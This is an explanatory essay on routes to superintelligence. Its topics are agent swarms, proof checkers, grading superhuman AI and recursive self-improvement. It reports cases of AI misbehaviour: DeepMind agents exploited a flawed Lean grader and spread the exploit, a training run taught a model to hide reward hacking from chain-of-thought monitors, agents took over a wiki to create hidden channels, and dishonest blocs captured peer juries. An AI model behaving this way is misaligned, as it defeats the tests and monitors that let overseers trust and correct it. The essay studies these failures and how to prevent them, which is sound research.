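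In both projects, people chose the theorem and directed the work, and mathematicians had already published a proof. The agents had to turn that proof, written for experts who can fill small gaps themselves, into one that a computer can check step by step. Axiom's agents found errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and from facts already proved. This makes a long proof easy to divide. Suppose an agent working on a long proof needs to know that the sum of two even numbers is even. It can write down this statement, mark it as unproved and carry on. A colleague can then prove it by writing the two numbers as 2k and 2m and showing that their sum is 2(k + m). Neither agent has to read the other's work, because they only need to share the statement. They don't have to trust each other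 either, because the checker rejects any faulty step. In the coordination example, the six minutes per colleague would shrink to almost nothing.

A checker also lets the group keep partial results. Suppose a proof has 40 steps, and an agent has a 10% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all 40 right in one attempt is 1 in 10⁴⁰, so even a billion agents working separately would almost certainly fail. But if a checker confirms each correct step and the group saves it, each step takes ten attempts on average, and the whole proof takes 400.

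This works only if someone knows which 40 steps to aim for. Published proofs supplied most of that plan for Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups, but agents working on an open problem have to work out the plan themselves.

Someone also has to check that the definitions are right. If an agent had defined "even" as "divisible by 4", the checker would still have accepted a correct proof about sums of such numbers, but the proof would have been of a different theorem. Most other work has no comparable checker. If a hundred agents each draft a chapter of a legal code, two chapters can contradict each other without any program detecting it.

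### The case against agent swarms

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argued that large groups of agents, often called swarms, are useful for speed but add much less intelligence, meaning the ability to solve harder problems. He compared experiments on parallel agents with the models forecasters use to predict an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The measured gains were far below those assumed in the models. When he extrapolated both to a billion agents, the gap grew to several orders of magnitude.

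Naam therefore finds it hard to see how even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He allows that better ways of dividing problems may be found, although the structure of AI research may limit how far it can be divided. He also says he would like to see more experiments and will revise his view as new data comes in.

The economist Noah Smith, who published the piece on his blog, replied in his introduction that this may not matter much, because the underlying models keep improving. That is a good reason to expect more capable AI, but the improvement would come from the other paths rather than from large groups of agents.

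*The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick, 2026) gives a reason to think that swarms will improve. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected that people would need to design groups of agents as carefully as they build companies. By October 2026, he had concluded instead that AI could learn to organise the work itself. If he is right, the low gains in earlier experiments may partly reflect poor organisation that newer models can avoid.

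A stronger reply is that speed can let agents solve harder problems. Agents that save their results can finish the 40-step proof, which no number of separate attempts would achieve. Human organisations work in a similar way, and they also lose time to meetings and misunderstandings. The report defines ASI by comparison with large groups of human experts, so a swarm can have strongly diminishing returns and still qualify if it outperforms them.

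This reply depends on whether the group can recognise progress. In mathematics, a checker can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it is useful. In fields where nobody can judge a half-finished idea, more agents mostly produce more ideas to sort through, and Naam's argument is much harder to answer.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows that swarms can also contribute to new mathematics. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. According to *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems* (Virani, 2026), OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the problem on 1 September 2026 and had an answer 88 hours later. If all the agents ran throughout, their combined running time was about 100 years.

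The case is weaker evidence about the value of using many agents. Virani mentions a debate over how much Tristan Buckmaster and others had guided OpenAI to its starting point. A single successful run also can't show whether 1,000 agents, or 100 agents that reasoned for longer, would have been enough.

### AGI as a society of agents

Bratton and colleagues think groups may matter even earlier, because AGI itself could arrive as a society of agents. Their evidence is that major transitions in the history of life, from the first multicellular organisms to human culture, have been highly social.

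Mark Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, summarises their argument that the best AI agents already divide work among several models, so an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude". The intelligence of such a group would lie largely in its scaffold, meaning the rules, procedures and feedback that connect the models. With a good scaffold, a group can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter.

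The third path would then have less to add, because a society that needed good coordination to reach AGI would already have made some of the gains that Genewein places between AGI and ASI. Its operators could still copy the whole society, but each copy would need enough compute to run all its members.

Mollick's experience is evidence against attributing so much of the intelligence to the scaffold. He recalls that people built elaborate systems to give models the right information and guide them through each task, and that newer models then learned to do much of this themselves. Hand-built scaffolds for groups of agents may become unnecessary in the same way. But a model that is good at organising other agents still needs agents to organise, so societies of agents could continue without hand-built scaffolds.

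Bratton and colleagues also hold that a group's performance doesn't depend directly on whether a person, an AI or another group fills a given role. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, agrees about the quality of the work but not about accountability. He argues that a regulator can't inspect a group whose membership keeps changing, but can ask who designed the system, what it is allowed to do and who answers for it when something goes wrong.

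## The simulated mathematics conference and the problem of evaluating superhuman AI

A proof checker lets agents build on each other's work without trusting each other, as long as it checks the theorem they meant to prove. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, some agents discovered that their checker didn't always do this and used this flaw to cheat. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues described the case on 3 September 2026 in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. The DeepMind Institute later published an essay about it, *Cheaters and whistleblowers in the agent swarm*.

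### How the conference worked

The researchers wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates and had not planned to study cheating, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. They ran 100 agents on a single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and told them they were peers at a scientific conference. The agents shared core instructions, but each had a randomly chosen mathematical persona.

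The agents had to prove 71 conjectures in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The conjectures ranged in difficulty from exercises to open questions, such as whether the square of a prime ever divides a Fermat number (3, 5, 17, 257, 65,537 and so on). The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library. Whenever the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library and closed that problem to the other agents.

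The instructions falsely warned that the grader would detect any attempt to get round it and give no credit. According to the technology site tbreak, the grader checked the form of each submission and whether Lean accepted it, but not whether it still proved the original conjecture.

### How the cheating spread

The first documented run began at 11:18. By 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 problems, about one every 90 seconds. One agent then found a way to get credit for a conjecture by proving something trivial, and saved the method in its notes for future runs. Other agents, who were searching the library for good techniques, found the fake proofs, worked out the method and copied it. Within 27 minutes the group had received credit for all 34 remaining problems, including the open ones.

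Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Share | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Cheated and shared the method |
| Converts | 5% | Refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused and organised resistance |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on honest proofs |

Only 38% of the agents noticed the cheating, and more than a third of those joined in. Since they all ran on the same model, the differences in their behavior must have come from their personas, chance and what each one read.

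One convert took the warning seriously until it saw the grader accept other agents' fakes, then wrote that the threat "now appears to be a bluff". Another tried to compete honestly but gave up after a cheater took a problem it was working on. The first-come rule put honest agents at a disadvantage, because one that started a 30-minute proof when the cheating began would have found the problem closed before it finished.

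One whistleblower audited the library and told three colleagues that they couldn't follow the new proofs because the proofs contained no mathematics. Another reproduced the flaw in a local test, refused to use it, posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. Others boycotted the task or asked the organisers to take away the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems. Several agents proposed a better check that would compare each proof with the original statement.

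None of this stopped the cheating. Agents could not remove fake proofs or penalise one another, and nobody read their complaints until the run was over.

### Sanctions and reporting channels

Paglieri and colleagues call the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". They expect that developers who only patch the grader will start an endless chase in which the cheaters are faster and more persistent. They instead draw on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. They recommend graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated offences, along with ways of settling disputes and a say for participants in making the rules.

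They also argue against cutting off communication between agents. The library spread the exploit, but it also let honest agents see the fraud. Agents without open channels may create hidden ones, as some OpenAI agents did when they took over a German wiki to talk to each other.

More simply, someone could have read the complaints as they arrived and paused the run. That might be enough for one experiment lasting an hour or two, but not for thousands running at once.

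Google DeepMind tested the institutional remedies in *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, published on 4 December. It used the same 71 conjectures and 100 agents, most of them running on Gemini 4 models. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) gives the results of more than 200 simulations. Without governance tools, 44% to 50% of all proofs were fraudulent, close to the 48% (34 of 71) in the September run. With the tools, the system retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender without sanctioning any honest agent. The researchers had not specifically told the agents to monitor each other.

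The weak point was the peer juries that decided on sanctions. A coordinated dishonest bloc of about half the agents could take them over and expel honest agents. If, for example, each jury had five random members and decided by majority, a bloc with 14% of the agents would control about 2% of the juries, one with 30% would control 16%, and one with 50% would control half. Every honest agent it expelled would increase its share. In the simulations, independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted such takeovers better.

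Expulsion may also work where deterrence fails. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and carried on. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a penalty. A fine may not deter such an agent, but expulsion stops it whatever its instructions are.

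Letting agents make their own rules has had mixed results. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents that shared a fishery write laws as computer code and vote on them. When fish were abundant, this raised the chance that the community survived without anyone starving, from 52.5% to 75%. When there weren't enough fish for everyone, the laws could not save the fishery, largely because agents often voted down those that would remove members. The members had done nothing wrong, so removing them was a harder decision than expelling a cheat.

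### What one simulated setting cannot show

The split into cheaters, converts and whistleblowers appeared again in independent runs, so it wasn't a fluke. But the exact percentages may depend on small details. In Rehm's fishery, the rate at which agents removed themselves rose from 2.5% to 91% when one sentence of framing was changed. A different warning, or a rule that let several agents share the credit for a problem, could have greatly changed the proportions at the conference.

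Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. The agents' notes are therefore an uncertain guide to why they cheated or refused. One agent guessed that the organisers had planted the open problems as a test, so some agents may have behaved better than they would have in ordinary use.

Fraud was also unusually easy to prove at this conference, because a suspicious agent could open a fake proof and see that it established nothing, or test the flaw itself. If a hundred agents had written legal strategies or theories of inflation, the whistleblowers would not have had such conclusive evidence.

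### Why every path needs a grader

All four of Genewein's paths depend on telling better work from worse. Scaling increasingly relies on reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt. A laboratory that tries a new kind of AI has to find out whether it is better than the old kind. Agents working on a long problem must judge which partial results to keep, and AI that improves AI must check that each change is an improvement.

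For AI well beyond the human level, such grading would have to be fast, cover many kinds of work and stay reliable where people can no longer judge the work. No existing method does all of this. Lean is fast and reliable, but only for statements that someone has translated into its formal language. Human experts can assess almost anything, but slowly. If a training run produced a million legal briefs and a lawyer needed an hour for each, grading them would take 500 working years. The lawyer might also miss the most important mistakes if the AI was better at law.

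Evaluation gets harder as tasks get larger. At the low end of the threshold for ASI, one problem takes experts 100,000 person-years to solve. If checking an answer took a hundredth of the effort of producing it, 1,000 experts would need a year to check a single answer.

Scientists already face a milder version of this problem. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's AI generated in one batch. Many came with proofs in Lean, which a computer can check, but people have to read the rest.

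### How optimization wears out a test

A grader that works well on easy tasks can fail badly on hard ones. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also mistakenly accepts one in every 1,000 wrong answers.

| Chance that an attempt is correct | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

On the hardest task, making more attempts doesn't help, because the search will usually find a mistake in the grader before it finds a solution. Similarly, the agents at the conference produced real proofs of the easier conjectures and fake proofs of the rest. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse by making wrong answers that pass the grader more and more common. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

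Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. By 2026 the best models scored about 98% on both WorkBench's office tasks and EmbedGym's firmware tasks, so EmbedGym had little room to measure further progress when it was published. Genewein and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report* for the same trend across many benchmarks.

It is hard to tell how capable a model is from a score near the top of a benchmark. In the formula that joins benchmarks into one scale, a two-point gain in ability raises a score of 50% to 88%, but raises a score of 98.2% only to 99.8%. On WorkBench, the best model failed about 16 of the 690 tasks. A model that made half as many mistakes would fail about 8, and that difference could be luck. Some of the failures might also come from errors in the test itself.

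A benchmark can stop being useful before any model has mastered it if its questions leak, as may have happened with several of the benchmarks in Zhu's price study. Developers can replace it with a harder one, but someone has to write questions that the best models can't answer and know the right answers. This gets more difficult as models overtake the people who write the questions.

### Google's accidental penalty

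Developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. If the model writes that it will make a program return the expected test results without doing the calculation, they can catch the cheating even if the program passes the tests. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. It was a small run that didn't contribute to any product. Cheng quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

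- Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of reward hacking in the solutions themselves increased by 26%.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had increased. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459.

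A model could avoid the penalty either by giving up a shortcut or by using it without mentioning it in the written reasoning. The second option kept the reward that the shortcut earned, so training favoured it, even without any intention to deceive. In a comparable run graded without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

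Google gives this case as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The evidence comes from one small run, and the signs of reward hacking are an indirect measure. Even so, it suggests that training on a model's reasoning makes that reasoning less useful for monitoring the model.

### Tests that programs write

One proposal is to have programs generate new tests, so that models can't memorise the questions. For example, a program can multiply two large prime numbers, and the model then has to recover them from the product. This question is easy to write and check but hard to answer, and larger primes make it harder.

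Few kinds of work have this structure. Even with software, a model that practises on faults inserted by a program may learn to recognise their style and still miss the faults that human programmers make. New questions also don't fix a flawed grading method. At the conference, the cheaters could have used the same trick on new conjectures, because it didn't depend on which conjecture they were given.

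### Contests between systems

A contest has no maximum score, since a better opponent makes it harder. Chess players use Elo ratings, in which a player rated d points above an opponent can expect an average score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91. If a new version of an AI regularly beats the old one by that margin, its developers can measure the improvement even when no human could follow the games.

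But ratings only measure how well systems do against the opponents they have met. In 2023 an amateur beat a Go program far stronger than any professional, using an odd strategy that another program had found by searching for weaknesses. Contests also need a way to decide who won. The rules of chess do this, but a debate about tax policy needs a judge, and the debaters may learn to persuade the judge instead of finding the right answer.

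### Scientific progress as a test

An AI could instead pursue an open-ended goal, such as curing diseases or predicting the results of new experiments. Results in patients would show whether a medicine works, however persuasive the AI's explanation was.

However, the results are slow and noisy. Suppose 10% of the medicines proposed by one AI succeed in trials, compared with 20% for its successor. Researchers would need to test about 200 medicines from each to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. By the time they had the results, both systems would be long out of date. Developers could use quicker signs of progress, such as published papers or reviewers' opinions, but an AI can learn to improve those without making any discoveries.

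### AI referees

Another AI could do the grading. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes an experiment in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were new and valid. AI referees work fast and can give an opinion on almost any subject.

Referees are most reliable where checking is easier than doing. A sudoku, for example, takes a minute to check but may take an hour to solve. Security flaws are partly like this, because a referee can often test whether an attack works. But to judge a legal strategy, a referee may need to understand the case as well as the author does. A referee that runs on the same model as the author may also miss the same errors. And if developers train an AI on a referee's verdicts, the AI can learn to exploit the referee's mistakes, as with any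 other grader.

People can audit the referees. If a referee gets 2% of its 100,000 decisions wrong, experts who re-examine a random 1,000 should find about 20 mistakes, if they can recognise them. If the work is beyond their understanding, they could still plant errors and count how many the referee catches. But people can only plant errors they can think of, and a superhuman system may make different ones.

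## Fourth path: AI that improves AI

AI systems already do part of AI research, such as writing tests and refereeing each other's findings. In the fourth path in Genewein's essay, "Recursive self-improvement (RSI)", they do more of it. This speeds up research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further.

In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good argued that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and so start an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio (2026) quotes this passage in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* and asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. In the longer report, Genewein and colleagues use the word to mean only that the process feeds back into itself, so no single machine has to rewrite its own code. The term would cover a company whose current model writes the training software for the next one.

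Under this broad definition, RSI has already begun. Faridi (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability* that Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, credits RSI for the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. But an AI assistant that saves a programmer an hour also fits the definition. For the step from AGI to ASI, it matters more whether the loop gets stronger as it runs.

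### Three ways to improve the next AI

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms and compare each with a way in which human abilities grew:

- Better code and designs, which they compare to genes. An AI might improve a network's architecture, its training algorithm or the chips it runs on. People can't edit their own genes quickly, but an AI can change code in seconds, so this mechanism could matter more for AI than it has for humans since our species appeared.
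- Better data, which they compare to culture. A proof, a software tool or a well-reasoned answer saves effort for whoever needs it next. A model can train on it or simply look it up, as a student uses a textbook.
- Better division of labour. Specialists need fewer resources for the same work, and the savings can support more specialists. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food, even with every physics book at hand.

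Suppose 1,000 general-purpose agents do a job, and specialists could do it with 20% less compute. The same compute could then run 1,250 specialists, and the larger group could divide the work into new specialities that save more compute. Specialization is the least developed of the three mechanisms, because today's groups of agents contain few true specialists. Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether specialization will play a major role.

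### AlphaZero and better data

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, shows how a system can improve through data alone. Its code stays the same while it repeats these steps:

1. A neural network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search program explores several hundred continuations, mostly those that the network favours.
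3. AlphaZero plays a move that did well in the search, and carries on against itself until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first guess comes closer to the search's choice, and its estimate closer to the actual result.

For example, the network might give move A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%. In 800 tries, the search finds that A loses a group of stones nine moves later, so it uses 560 of the tries on B, 200 on A and 40 on C. Training then shifts the network towards 70% for B, 25% for A and 5% for C. In the next similar position, the network gives B the highest probability from the start, and the search can use its 800 tries to look further ahead. By repeating this, AlphaZero became superhuman at all three games.

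Go is an easy case for self-improvement. The rules determine exactly who has won and give the computer a perfect simulator, in which it can play millions of games for the price of the electricity and chips. Because AlphaZero plays against itself, its opponent is always about equally strong. AI research has no rule that determines which of two models is more intelligent, and the agents at the simulated mathematics conference showed how easily a flawed grader can reward the wrong thing.

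Before AI agents can practise office work, someone has to build an environment for them to practise in. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry, already worth about $10 billion, that sells these environments to AI laboratories. To teach an agent about cross-border company buyouts, for instance, a supplier hires an expert to design realistic documents and spreadsheets, a task and the criteria for success. AI agents can now help, for example by interviewing the expert. This speeds up the loop, but a person still sets the criteria for success.

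### AlphaEvolve and better code

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, improves programs by having a language model propose changes to the code. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve has found faster ways to multiply matrices, which takes up much of the computation in AI models, and has also found improvements to circuits on production chips.

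These are also easy cases, because a computer can test every candidate. It can check that a new multiplication method gives the right answer or that a new circuit behaves like the old one, and it can measure the improvement.

According to Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), one of AlphaEvolve's discoveries cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. That would save about $10 million on a billion-dollar training run, but it would take about 110 such cuts a year to produce the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that Genewein and colleagues assume. A system like this would have to find improvements continually and in every part of the process to set the pace of AI research.

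Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a stricter design in 2003. His "Gödel machine" would rewrite its code only after proving that the new version was better. Gödel's theorem means that the machine could not prove the value of every useful change. AlphaEvolve avoids this problem by testing changes instead, but tests can miss faults.

### A model of the loop

Economists have a standard formula for how research effort turns into progress. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) applies it to AI software:

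growth rate of A = constant × E^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of the software, for example how much work it gets out of a given set of chips.
- E is research effort, counting both people and AI.
- λ (lambda) describes the returns to more effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress twice as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work or have to wait for results.
- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces only half the growth rate once the software is four times as good.

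If AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, effort grows in step with the software. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. E can then be replaced by A:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates when λ is larger than β and slows down when λ is smaller. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

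The table shows the results if the first doubling takes one year.

| | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 0.87 years | 1 year | 1.15 years |
| Tenth doubling | 0.29 years | 1 year | 3.5 years |
| First ten doublings together | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| First twenty doublings together | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |

The middle column shows exponential growth, like a savings account with a fixed interest rate. The left column shows hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity. An account would grow this way if it paid 5% on a balance of $100, 10% on $200 and 20% on $400.

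In the left column, even infinitely many doublings would take only 7.7 years. Mathematicians call the point where growth becomes infinite a singularity. Ray Solomonoff discussed this possibility for self-improving AI in 1985, and the popular term "the Singularity" comes from this idea. Nothing physical can grow without limit, so Genewein and colleagues expect some friction to bend the curve into an S-shape long before that point, but they don't know when.

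### Ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence on how quickly research gets harder comes from computer chips. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping Moore's law going now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s.

The growth model suggests that this is weak evidence against an explosion. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years for four decades, it doubled 20 times and rose about a millionfold. An 18-fold increase in researchers is 4.2 doublings. When progress is steady, dividing the doublings of output by the doublings of effort gives the ratio λ/β, here 20/4.2, or about 4.8. Progress accelerates if this ratio is above 1 and effort grows in step with output. Better chips did not produce more chip researchers at the same rate, so Moore's law didn't accelerate. The true ratio may be lower, since chip researchers also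 came to rely on much more expensive equipment.

Genewein and colleagues stress that a company could quickly run 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher, by taking chips from other work within hours or installing new ones within weeks. They also calculate that growth in effective compute would allow an 18-fold increase in a little over a year at the same cost. But that calculation uses the tenfold annual rate, which includes rising investment. If spending stays the same and compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the increase takes almost two years, which is still far less than four decades.

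*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ratio, called r, to AI software. It relies on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. The paper describes the data as limited and the uncertainty as substantial. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Thore Graepel (a co-author of *From AGI to ASI*), as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

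The estimate of r depends on how researchers measure progress, because gains that appear only at larger scale inflate it. In Davidson's made-up example, efficiency improves 3.3-fold a year, but only 2.5-fold at constant scale. If research inputs doubled every year, the first figure would give an r of 1.7 and the second an r of 1.3. A correction of this size would leave r above 1, but a much larger one would not.

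Even a reliable value of r would not show how sudden an explosion would be. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last. If both numbers are a tenth as large, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.99 times as long, and the acceleration would be hard to notice for many years.

### Whether experiments need more compute

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu studied how far research labour can replace that compute. A team with few chips might think harder and run only the most promising tenth of its experiments. If it finds almost as many improvements as it would by running them all, labour is a good substitute for compute. But if every idea needs a large training run to show whether it works, extra researchers will mostly wait for compute.

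Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. It is above 1 when the two are good substitutes and below 1 when each is of little use without the other. The table uses Whitfill and Wu's formula, with equal weight on researchers and compute, to show how much effective research effort increases when a laboratory gets more researchers but no more compute.

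| Increase in researchers | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 30 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| 10,000 times | 2,550 times | 100 times | 2 times |

With a σ of 0.5, even unlimited researchers could only double the effective effort. An explosion from software alone would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could have set it off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

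They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024, as wages rose and compute became cheaper. One version of their model gave a σ of 2.58, meaning that a laboratory would use about 28% more compute per researcher if wages rose 10% relative to the price of compute. Another version, based on the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models, gave −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers would not help unless the laboratory could also run more large experiments.

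The two versions lead to different conclusions because a calculation costs less than it did in 2014, but the largest models have grown faster than prices have fallen, so an experiment at close to full size costs far more.

The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every laboratory always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The practical question is how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Scaling laws allow some extrapolation but are little help with new methods whose advantage appears only at large scale. If AI became better at predicting large results from small trials, the shortage would ease.

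*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also considers the compute needed to run AI researchers and to train the next model. A chip doing either job can't run experiments at the same time.

### Waiting for training runs and factories

Some steps take time no matter how many researchers there are. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. In the accelerating column of the doubling table, the eleventh doubling would take exactly three months. If every doubling needed a new training run of that length, acceleration would stop there, after 5.8 years and a thousandfold improvement, though software could still become 16 times better each year. Companies might avoid some of this delay by training an existing model further.

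Chips take much longer, because manufacturers have to design them, equip factories and build data centres. *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, from the research organisation Forethought, estimates the chance that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. If these judgements are right, the loops most likely to keep accelerating are also the slowest, so an explosion might start in software, stall and resume years later as new factories open.

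### When several loops work together

A loop too weak to sustain itself may become strong enough when combined with others. Suppose each software improvement leads to a further one 0.8 times as large. A 10% gain then brings another 8%, then 6.4%, and the total approaches 50% as the gains shrink. If better software also leads to better chips, and this adds 0.3 to the multiplier, each gain is 1.1 times as large as the last and growth accelerates.

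*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyses such combinations. Its model has a technological loop, in which progress in one research field helps others, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years.

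The six-year figure depends on full automation of software research, which no laboratory has achieved. In the model, tasks that resist automation don't prevent an explosion if the automation of other tasks advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues, who cite this finding, add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress. The simulation shows that an explosion could happen before robots or AI take over the whole economy, but it provides little evidence of when.

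### Naam's case against an intelligence explosion

Ramez Naam, who doubts that agent swarms can make major breakthroughs, is also sceptical about self-improvement. In September, he argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. In the earlier example, this would mean that each improvement led to a further one only 0.1 to 0.2 times as large. A 10% gain would then grow to a total of 11% to 12.5% before the effect died out.

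Naam's main reasons are:

- Real research is harder than the tasks in benchmarks and forecasts, so high scores overstate how much AI helps.
- Large increases in the amount of work AI does bring much smaller increases in progress.
- Keeping up the present pace has taken exponentially growing resources. Better AI may be necessary just to maintain that pace.
- There was no sign of runaway acceleration in the data available to him.

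He still expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. He also concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change his conclusion. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, took a similar position in March, predicting a year or more of rapid progress but no fast takeoff.

The argument about resources is particularly strong because spending on AI hardware can't keep growing at its recent rate. Once that growth slows, AI researchers would have to make up for the lost growth in compute before they could speed up AI progress.

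One reply is that the loop's current strength is a poor guide to its later strength. Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 human researchers and enough AI to do the work of another 1,000. If the AI software becomes twice as efficient, total research effort rises by 17%, from 6,000 to 7,000. If the AI already does the work of a million researchers, the same improvement almost doubles the total. The loop can therefore be weak for years and become much stronger as AI takes over most of the work. Chan and colleagues agree with Naam that the gains from automation haven't reached the threshold for an explosion, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

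Another reply is that acceleration has now appeared. In November the evaluation organisation METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that this understates the effect because AI assistance adds no chips or data, so it must have made research work far more than twice as fast to double overall progress.

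Linch's reasoning also supports part of Naam's case. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace of progress takes four times the research effort, and if λ is 0.25, it takes 16 times. The more research effort AI has to add for each doubling, the smaller λ must be and the less likely it is to exceed β. A single doubling is evidence that AI helps a great deal, but not that the next doubling will be easier.

Noah Smith, who published Naam's article, is agnostic about an intelligence explosion and doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, because he expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way. But whether the same change took two years or 14 would matter a great deal to a government or company trying to adapt.

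### What Genewein concludes about self-improvement

The essay presents self-improvement as one of several emerging routes to superintelligence that can compound one another. Genewein treats these routes as a matter for research and governance and does not predict an intelligence explosion.

Genewein and colleagues write in the longer report that it is unclear whether, or how much, self-improvement will matter for the step from AGI to ASI. It might stall early because nobody can evaluate the results fast enough, or the resources needed to sustain it might grow too quickly. But they find it plausible that AGI will eventually play a significant part in AI research even if it is no better at research than people, because companies could run many fast copies.

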